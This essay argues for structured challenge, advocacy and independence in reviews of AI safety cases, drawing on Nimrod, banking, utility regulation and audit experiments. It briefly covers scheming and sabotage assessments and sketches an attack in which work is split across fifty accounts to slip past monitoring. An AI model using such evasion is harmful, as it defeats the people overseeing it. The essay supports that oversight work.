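People who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this confirmation bias one of her main objections to safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably their most high-profile critic. She argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe instead, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related complaint. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, he thinks safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

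The challenge role is a partial answer to Leveson. The developer still argues that the system is safe, but somebody else has the job of finding where that argument fails. Challengers have biases too, and may become attached to a weak objection. The developer's right of reply gives some protection against this.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

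He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturer installed the original duct in about 1969, its successor added another in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment followed in about 1989.

The safety case was the best opportunity to find this danger. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

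BAE listed the fire hazard from the duct, as hazard H73, but never properly assessed it. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", H73 among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately hid the scale of this unfinished work from its customer and gave the impression that the job was complete.

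The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

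The project team still had to deal with the hazards that BAE had left open. Engineers had written down the right doubt about H73, but the team classed it as "Tolerable" and accepted the remaining risk without good grounds. An objections log would fail in the same way if the person accepting a risk didn't have to give reasons that someone else would read. There was another warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. In a well-run log, an accident like that would automatically reopen the entry.

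Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He also blamed pressure from above. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent while demand for the aircraft grew. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a tier of senior officers above him.

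In 1998, an official airworthiness review warned that the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten safety. The ministry's notes of a meeting on the report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A duty to answer would have required officials to say which findings they thought were wrong.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but making them much shorter and writing them in-house. He wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major part in the work, since none of those at the Nimrods' base had contributed to the original safety case. He also proposed the name "Risk Case", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. This is a different idea from the risk cases that outsiders write. He also wanted an independent authority to oversee military airworthiness.

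The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government had set up the Authority in April 2010 in response to the review. It also introduced "duty holders", senior people who are personally responsible for the risks to life from the aircraft they operate. Haddon-Cave welcomed this change at the time. Duty holders are a good model for the named person in an objections log.

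Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That is hard to prove, because most of the wreckage disappeared, and BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The evidence about the review process is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on what started the fire.

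The Nimrod was not an isolated case. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. British regulators now use the Nimrod as a teaching example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has an appendix on it, and the MAA's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on the pitfalls. A new reviewing body could give both to its staff.

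### Experiments on reviewers

The Nimrod example shows that a review without challenge can fail, but it doesn't show that structured challenge works better, and there is little evidence on that question. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues were still asking which research methods could establish whether safety cases are effective at all.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case is only weak evidence that a structured method helps reviewers find problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits its structured method with bringing important concerns to light. But the same reviewers had already read the case without a set method, and they spent far longer on the structured stage. The extra time alone might have produced many of the same findings.

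Software engineers have run better experiments on a related task. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili gave graduate students software specifications with known faults. Some students used a general checklist, some had no set method, and others each looked for a particular class of fault. Those looking for a particular class found the most faults, while those with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Group meetings didn't increase the total, because for every new fault a group discovered, it lost about one that an individual had already found.

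Some later studies did not find the same advantage for targeted reading, and a software specification is simpler than a safety case. The result still supports the DeepMind reviewers' advice to read alone before meeting, and suggests assigning each reviewer a different part of the argument to attack.

A reviewing body could run the missing experiment itself by planting faults in old safety cases and randomly assigning reviewers either to read them normally or to fill in an objections log, with the same time for both groups. It should count false alarms as well as planted faults found, because a reviewer who raises a hundred doubts will probably catch more real faults than one who raises ten, but the developer has to answer all hundred.

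### Effective challenge in banking

Banks have a longer history of organised challenge. They rely on statistical models to set prices, judge borrowers and estimate possible losses, so a faulty model can be expensive. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which it asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". It defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on the影challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

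A challenge team needs good incentives, competence and influence, and will probably fail if it lacks any of them. Its incentives are better when it works separately from the model's builders and its members don't lose pay for finding a fault. It is competent if it understands the model well enough to question it, and it has influence if managers respect its findings and act on them. QinetiQ had influence over the Nimrod safety case because its approval counted. But its representative at the critical meeting was badly prepared, and the company apparently saw little reason to hold up the work.

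In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge" and lists its conditions as expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. Incentives are no longer part of the definition, although the guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them.

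The new guidance is a limited precedent for AI. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover frontier models even when a bank uses them.

Two of its practical suggestions would still suit a reviewing body. One is to keep records that help track recommendations, responses and exceptions, much as an objections log does. The other is that in urgent cases a bank may use a model before anyone has finished checking it, but should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer that goes ahead before an objection is resolved could do the same.

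### Independent auditors and internal teams

In UK defence, the nearest equivalent to a challenger is the independent safety auditor, a person or team from outside the project who checks whether the project has followed its safety plan and whether the resulting safety work is sound. The auditor reports any faults, but the project's managers remain responsible for safety and decide how to respond.

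The Nimrod project team never properly appointed anyone to challenge the safety case. QinetiQ acted as "independent advisor" instead, and the review found that it failed to clarify its role at any stage. The ministry could therefore believe that QinetiQ had checked the work even if QinetiQ thought it was only there to help. A challenger's terms of appointment should list the documents it must read and state what its signature means.

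Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team challenges its colleagues' work. Like METR, it reviewed the company's 2025 assessment of sabotage risk, and Anthropic revised the assessment with both teams over several rounds. The company says this led it to substantially change its account of how a model could cause harm. It also changed its training, partly to make the models' written reasoning reflect more faithfully what they are doing.

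Some of the reviewers' concerns were not accepted, and the report and both reviews were published without waiting for a consensus. This was more useful to readers than a delay or an artificial agreement would have been. An appendix to the report lists some possible improvements, but an objections log would go further by including an answer to every concern.

An internal team can start early and already knows the system, but the developer controls its members' pay and careers. An outside auditor is freer to raise unwelcome objections, but needs time to learn how the system works and may depend on the developer for its next contract. A reviewing body can benefit from both by asking for the internal team's objections and entering them in the log first. Outsiders could then see how the developer treated its own staff's doubts, and the internal team would have a reason to press objections that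 managers might otherwise pressure it to drop.

### Making the answers count

The main advantage of the challenge role is that it can improve a safety case while leaving the decision, and responsibility for the system, with the developer. The reviewing body doesn't need a settled pass mark, because it can question the power-grid exercises without deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its own report, even though METR had no power to stop a release.

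Over time, though, challenge can become a formality, as the challengers learn which objections the developer will tolerate and the developer gets better at writing replies than at fixing faults. Assigning someone to play the critic doesn't solve this. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. The body should look for reviewers who have real doubts about the system, change them regularly and test them with planted faults. It should also count how often an objection leads to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a narrower claim. If the developer has answered a year's objections with explanations alone, either its safety cases are excellent or the reviewers are no longer challenging them seriously.

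Reviewers can also keep raising doubts indefinitely, since they can always ask for one more test. A sensible rule is to stop when the remaining doubts would not change the decision even if all of them were true. The DeepMind reviewers applied a similar standard. This rule covers only the doubts that somebody has thought of, so the body also needs some idea of how many it has missed.

Software inspectors sometimes estimate this by borrowing a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Two reviewers work separately. If one finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

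N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), and they have found 14 between them, so about one remains. If only 3 faults are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 and they have found 19, so they should keep looking. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewers work independently and all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers will notice the obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low. It also doesn't measure how serious the missing faults are. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the work is finished, though a small one is still a good reason to continue.

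Deadlines also help, as long as neither side can exploit them. An objection the developer has not answered in time should stay open, so that the developer gains nothing by staying silent. Once the named person has closed an objection, the challengers should need new evidence to raise it again.

A developer may answer an objection badly and release the model anyway. To discourage this, it should have to publish every open objection and accepted risk, along with its answers, when it releases the model. If the details would help an attacker, the developer can publish a one-line description and give the regulator the full entry. Customers and insurers can then see which doubts the developer accepted. If the model later causes harm, investigators will know who accepted the risk and why.

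The FDA has granted approvals after negative votes, so making objections public does not always stop a decision. For an irreversible decision, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, a government could require the developer to wait until every objection that would defeat the whole safety case is closed. The named person could then block a release by refusing to close an objection, and would need to be subject to the same published standard, deadlines and appeals as any other gatekeeper.

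## The advocacy role: arguing for danger or for the public

Unlike a challenger, an advocate argues for one conclusion about the system and leaves the decision to someone else. A government could pay a team of experts to argue that a particular system is dangerous. It could also create a permanent public advocate with a legal right to see the developer's evidence, object to its plans and appeal against the regulator's decision. AI researchers have proposed the expert team, and much of the experience with public advocates comes from American electricity regulation.

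### Putting an AI system on trial

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a risk case alongside each safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". Outside experts would write the risk case, to cover dangers that the developer's document might leave out. The two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person before the regulator decided. Researchers at York have criticised replacing safety cases with risk cases, but this proposal keeps both.

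Clymer and colleagues model the hearing on the FDA's advisory committees, which have outside experts, public meetings and formal votes. But an FDA committee hears from the company and the agency's own reviewers, not from a team hired to argue against the drug, so the committees' record can't show how well a hearing with such a team would work.

In the power-grid example, the risk team would describe an attack from start to finish. An amateur might buy better software tools, spread the work over fifty accounts so that the monitoring software detects only harmless fragments, and choose a small utility with old equipment. The team would have to support each step with a test or a real precedent. The resulting risk case shows how doubts that an objections log could list separately combine into a disaster.

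Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. They suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, and give other outside experts a reason to take part. A levy on developers could pay for this, provided the regulator chooses the team that makes the risk case. That team might need less funding than the one making the safety case, because it has to establish only one route to harm, while a safety case has to rule out all of them.

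The judge needs a standard of proof. Unlike a criminal court, which presumes innocence, a safety case leaves the burden of proof on the developer. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while the system is in use. By that standard, the risk team would win if it showed that the chance was 1 per cent, even though the system would probably not cause a catastrophe. The judge should therefore decide whether the developer has shown that the risk is acceptable, taking the risk team's reply into account, rather than which side is more likely to be right. Both sides need to know the threshold in advance. The judge also needs the skill to recognise when both are wrong, and the power to order a test that neither wants to run.

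### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

A government might prefer to pay one neutral investigator to look at both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can fail. The example below uses invented numbers and follows the version of their model in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

Suppose a developer has given a few trusted customers access to a model. The regulator can withdraw the model, open it to the public or leave things as they are. It will withdraw the model if it sees evidence of a serious new danger, and open it if it sees evidence of an effective new safeguard. If it sees both or neither, it will change nothing.

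Searching for either kind of evidence costs $60,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The regulator can't prove how hard anyone searched or write a contract that pays for good evidence, so it can only pay according to its final decision. If somebody carries out both searches, the possible results are:

| Evidence found | Chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 24% | Withdraw the model |
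| Safeguard only | 24% | Open it to the public |
| Both | 16% | No change |
| Neither | 36% | No change |

A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision changes, in either direction, has a 40 per cent chance of earning it if she searches for only one kind of evidence. Searching for both raises her chance to only 48 per cent, because she sometimes finds both kinds and they cancel each other out. The second search costs her $60,000 and adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $750,000 to make it worthwhile. On average, the regulator would pay her $360,000 for work that costs her $120,000.

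If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not raise her chance, so no bonus could persuade her to do it. Rewarding her for leaving things unchanged would not help either, because she could earn that reward by doing nothing.

Suppose the regulator hires two advocates. One earns a bonus only if the regulator withdraws the model, the other only if it opens the model to the public. Neither can win without searching, and if both search, each has a 24 per cent chance of winning. A bonus of $250,000 is then enough, because 24 per cent of $250,000 is $60,000. The regulator gets both searches for an average of $120,000, a third of what the neutral investigator would cost.

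More generally, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the smallest bonus that works is

- K / [x(1 − 2x)] for the neutral investigator, if x is below one half
- K / [x(1 − x)] for each advocate

Beniers and colleagues add that having the advocates take turns can help. If both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and may give up. When they take turns, the regulator can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found, for example by paying for evidence that cancels it out. Taking turns costs less but takes longer. It also suits safety cases, because the risk team can reply to a finished argument.

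### Unequal access to evidence

The example assumes that both advocates are equally good at finding evidence. A frontier developer knows how it trained the model and can test it at any time, while an outside team might have only a few weeks with the finished product. Suppose the outside team's chance of finding evidence of danger falls to 10 per cent and the developer's chance of finding evidence for its side stays at 40 per cent. The regulator would then approve the model for public release 36 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.9) instead of 24 per cent, although the model is no safer.

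A larger bonus would make the outside team willing to search, but only better access would help it find anything. Until the team has that access, the judge should treat its failure to find a danger as weak evidence of safety.

The model also assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence. But while building its system, a developer may find bad results that it would rather not show a regulator. Beniers and colleagues cite work by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which a sophisticated decision-maker draws conclusions from what an interested party leaves out. A judge of AI systems can do this only if they know which tests the developer should have run.

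In practice, a government would probably pay a risk team a fixed fee, and the team's wish to win would come from its beliefs and reputation. The case for advocates may still hold with a fixed fee. *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, allows contracts that pay for information and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than neutral experts. All of this is theory, however, and it doesn't show how much advocates would improve a government's decisions about AI.

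### Advocates for electricity customers

When an American electricity utility wants to raise its prices, a state commission usually holds a rate review. It hears evidence about the utility's costs and decides how much profit its shareholders may earn. These decisions greatly affect ordinary customers, but they could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings, according to *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a guide from the National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP). Many state legislatures therefore created consumer advocates in the 1970s and 1980s, when electricity prices were rising steeply and people feared that utilities had captured their regulators. By 2022 only five states had none, according to NCEP.

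Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, describe how the publicly funded offices work. An advocate has a right to all the evidence the utility files with the commission. It can call its own expert witnesses at the hearing and appeal to the courts afterwards, but it has no vote. The commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

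In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison wanted to raise its prices to bring in another $337 million a year, and asked for an 11 per cent return on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it allowed only 10.045 per cent, slightly less than its own staff had recommended.

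There are similar reasons to have a public advocate in AI reviews. Large companies that want to use a new model can hire lawyers to argue for an early release. People who depend on the power grid might never use the model, and few of them would follow a technical hearing about it. An advocate could argue for stronger safeguards on their behalf, or ask who would pay for the damage if the safeguards failed.

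### How much the advocates changed

Fremeth and colleagues examined 1,349 rate reviews of 186 utilities between 1980 and 2007. They tried to separate the advocates' effect from lasting differences between states, and adjusted for interest rates, fuel costs and state politics. They also had to allow for timing, because utilities usually choose when to ask for a review and may wait if they expect a tough one.

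Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average. The overall average return was 13.5 per cent. For a typical utility, this cut annual operating income by about $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent. If the utility passed on the whole saving equally, a household would pay about $6 less a year. Utilities in these states were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in any given year.

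The estimated effect on returns ranges from 0.33 to 0.83 percentage points, depending on the method. The highest estimate uses the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict whether a state has a consumer advocate. This works only if ombudsmen have no other connection to electricity decisions. But Fremeth and colleagues suggest that states with ombudsmen may be more sympathetic to consumers, which could influence a commission directly. Also, most of the states that gained an advocate during the study did so by 1984, which leaves only a few earlier years for comparison.

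*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions mattered more than economic ones, such as rising fuel costs, in determining which states created advocates. Some of the apparent effect of advocates may therefore come from politicians who wanted lower prices and would have pressed the commission for them anyway.

The lower returns suggest that a small office with strong rights can influence a regulator against much richer opponents. They don't show that the regulator's decisions improved, since a return can be too low as well as too high. An advocate for AI safety would help if regulators tended to be too lenient, but could make their decisions worse if they were already too strict.

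Advocates also favour some members of the public over others. Fremeth and colleagues estimated that advocates saved the average household another $42 a year by shifting costs to industrial and commercial customers, though only three states adopted an advocate during the period they studied. Elected politicians often appoint the advocates and have reason to please voters. An AI advocate appointed in the same way might neglect people abroad, who could also be harmed by a dangerous model but have no vote.

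It is unclear why the number of reviews fell. Utilities may have controlled their costs better because they expected tougher questions, or they may have just avoided hearings. An AI developer could avoid a hearing about public release by using its model only internally, so the advocate's rights should also cover dangerous internal use. Fremeth and colleagues warn that the results may not apply in countries such as the UK, where regulators have weaker duties to answer the evidence put to them.

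### Tripartism

Consumer advocates mainly argue in formal hearings, but regulators and companies settle many questions in private. If the same official deals with the same company for years, the two sides can learn to trust each other and solve problems without going to court. That familiarity also makes it easier for the company to win over or bribe the official. Regularly replacing officials reduces this risk but makes cooperation harder.

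Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a solution in their 1991 article *Tripartism* and developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would add a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and company, such as an environmental group for pollution or a trade union for safety at work. The group could see everything the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations with the company. It could also take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator, which goes further than a consumer advocate's right to appeal.

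A company that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If N groups had these rights, and winning over the regulator or any one group cost L, the company would have to spend (N + 1)L for the same gain. Some activists would refuse any offer.

The groups might still side with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this. Other groups could compete for the seat, and members could replace a leader who had become too friendly with the company. But members need to know what their leader agreed to, and AI makes this difficult because a developer can't send thousands of people instructions for getting around a safeguard against biological weapons. One compromise would be to let two or three rival groups each choose an expert with security clearance. The groups' members would not see the secret evidence, but each expert would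 know that a rival had seen it too.

Another danger is a group that attacks every company, including those that cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite think excluding such groups causes much of this behaviour. A group that can't see the evidence can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so it has reason to attack both. Its leaders may also stage symbolic fights because they have no real gains to offer their members. Access to evidence and negotiations should make the group more reasonable. It would still have to persuade a judge before it could punish anyone.

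This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own argument "purely theoretical", and one study they discuss seems to contradict it. John Scholz compared workplace safety in 34 American states and found that enforcement worked less well where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers made, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* also argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many ways interest groups influence regulators.

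### Exaggeration, delay and secrets

An advocate has a reason to exaggerate and to leave out inconvenient facts. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision-maker who relies on one adviser. The more the adviser's opinion differs from the decision-maker's, the harder the adviser works to find information, but the less of it they reveal. An opponent can expose some of what an advocate leaves out, but not the results of tests that only the advocate has seen. The judge should therefore require both sides to hand over all their relevant test results, including those that weaken their own case. After each hearing, the judge should publish which claims failed, and the regulator should stop hiring risk teams that repeatedly mislead it.

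Advocacy can also push the two sides further apart. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) argues that companies facing more opposition in hearings invest more in building their own support. AI developers might respond to a public advocate by recruiting customers and politicians to speak for them. The judge can make this less useful by ignoring support that comes without evidence. But opponents can cooperate too. Consumer advocates and utilities sometimes agree on a joint proposal before the hearing.

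Two written arguments and a hearing take longer than one review, and an appeal takes longer still. The regulator can save time by giving the risk team an early draft of the safety case, setting deadlines for both sides and holding trials only for decisions that could do great harm. The law should also settle in advance whether a release must wait for an appeal. The release should wait if the developer wants to publish a dangerous model's weights, but it can usually go ahead if the developer could still withdraw the model.

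More advocates also mean more people who could leak the developer's secrets. This risk is manageable if only a few named experts see the most sensitive material, under the same security rules as the developer's staff. Outsiders can't check the advocate as well when the public version leaves out the dangerous details, so the judge should confirm that this version is fair.

Trust is harder to protect if the same body acts as both advocate and judge. In 2015 the Canadian province of Ontario made its energy regulator responsible by law for organising the representation of consumers in the regulator's own proceedings (*Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*, Energy Regulation Quarterly). There was a gap to fill, because large industrial and commercial customers dominated the existing system (Ivey Business School, 2016). But a utility that loses such a case may suspect that the regulator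 had already taken the consumers' side, and consumers who lose may wonder how hard the regulator's chosen representatives argued.

Separate teams within one organisation would reduce the problem, but they would still share a budget and a chief executive. An AI regulator that wants to hear the case for danger should pay an independent body to make it. AISI would be a poor choice if it also tests models for the regulator, since developers would have reason to doubt test results from an organisation tasked with arguing that their models are dangerous.

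## How independent the reviewers need to be

The founder of a reviewing body needs a definition of independence that outsiders can check, because people often call a body independent merely for having a different name and address from the developer. The table divides independence into six parts, each of which leaves evidence in contracts, budgets or appointment letters. It lists developers and ministers separately because a body can be independent of one but not the other.

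| What to check | Distance from developers | Distance from ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whether a developer can withhold money after an unwelcome finding | Whether a minister can cut the budget at short notice |
| Who appoints and dismisses the leaders | Whether the industry has a say | Whether a minister must give a reason for dismissing them |
| Who picks the reviewer for each case | Whether the developer can choose or reject people | Whether a minister can move a case to another team |
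| Who approves publication | Whether the developer can veto a report or only redact it | Whether officials must clear the text first |
| Where staff come from and go next | Past jobs, shares and job offers | Whether their next post depends on the ministry |
| Whether the body must promote the industry | Whether its income rises with the industry's sales | Whether its ministry has targets for growth or investment |

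### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence is about who picks and pays the reviewer. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Under the scheme's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

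*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost them about 40,000 rupees, so many were evidently not taking them all.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

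- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

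Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne dust and soot, they had reported 7 per cent of readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

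Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants they had not chosen. The improvement therefore came from the same firms becoming more truthful when their terms changed, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

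The factories in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties, made the largest cuts. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator could act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes work only in combination, because a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if they were not assigned. The failing system already had a three-year limit on working for the same plant, so regular rotation alone was not enough.

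The experiment is a better guide to reviewers' incentives than to how a reviewing body should check their work. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can show whether a safety case is right. If two teams disagree about a safety case, the body knows that something needs attention but not which team is wrong. It could still have a second team repeat one review in five, and it should not tell the first team which reviews will be repeated.

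### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it can delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to its engineers. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered the flight-control software MCAS.

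Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In an internal 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing delegates who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing paid these reviewers, picked them and controlled their careers, so the arrangement failed almost every test in the first column of the table.

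Lack of independence does not fully explain why the FAA misjudged MCAS. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a fully independent reviewer might have believed them too. When Congress reformed certification in 2020, it kept delegation because the FAA could not match Boeing's knowledge of its own aircraft. But Congress required the FAA to approve each new delegate and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with delegates. A regulator that let an AI developer's internal safety team approve safety cases on its behalf would need at least the same protections.

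### Agencies that promoted and regulated

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. The new agency took over many of the old one's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

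Until 2010 a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Government investigators found that staff at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals and sports tickets from the industry. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company, and reported no violations.

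In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. One federal agency had handled offshore leasing, revenue and safety, and the government then divided this work among three new bodies. The companies' decisions on the rig caused the blowout, so nobody can show that a separate safety agency would have prevented it. In 2016 Congress's auditors still found long-standing weaknesses in the new safety bureau's work.

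Splitting an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry removes a reason to be lenient, but its staff take their habits and contacts with them. It is easier to keep the job of promoting the industry out of a reviewing body from the start.

### METR's report on four companies

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful test of how independent a reviewer can be without legal backing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

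No company had the right to approve that report. The companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

The companies kept other kinds of control. Any company could leave the pilot without explanation at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

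METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim it could not defend is good practice. Losing the comparisons matters more, because a government with few inspectors needs to know which developer to watch most closely.

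This pressure did not come from fees. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded body depends on a developer that can end its access at any time.

The rights METR won in the pilot did not carry over to its other work. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a month after the report, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. Readers need to know the terms of each review, because they cannot infer them from the reviewer's reputation.

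### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

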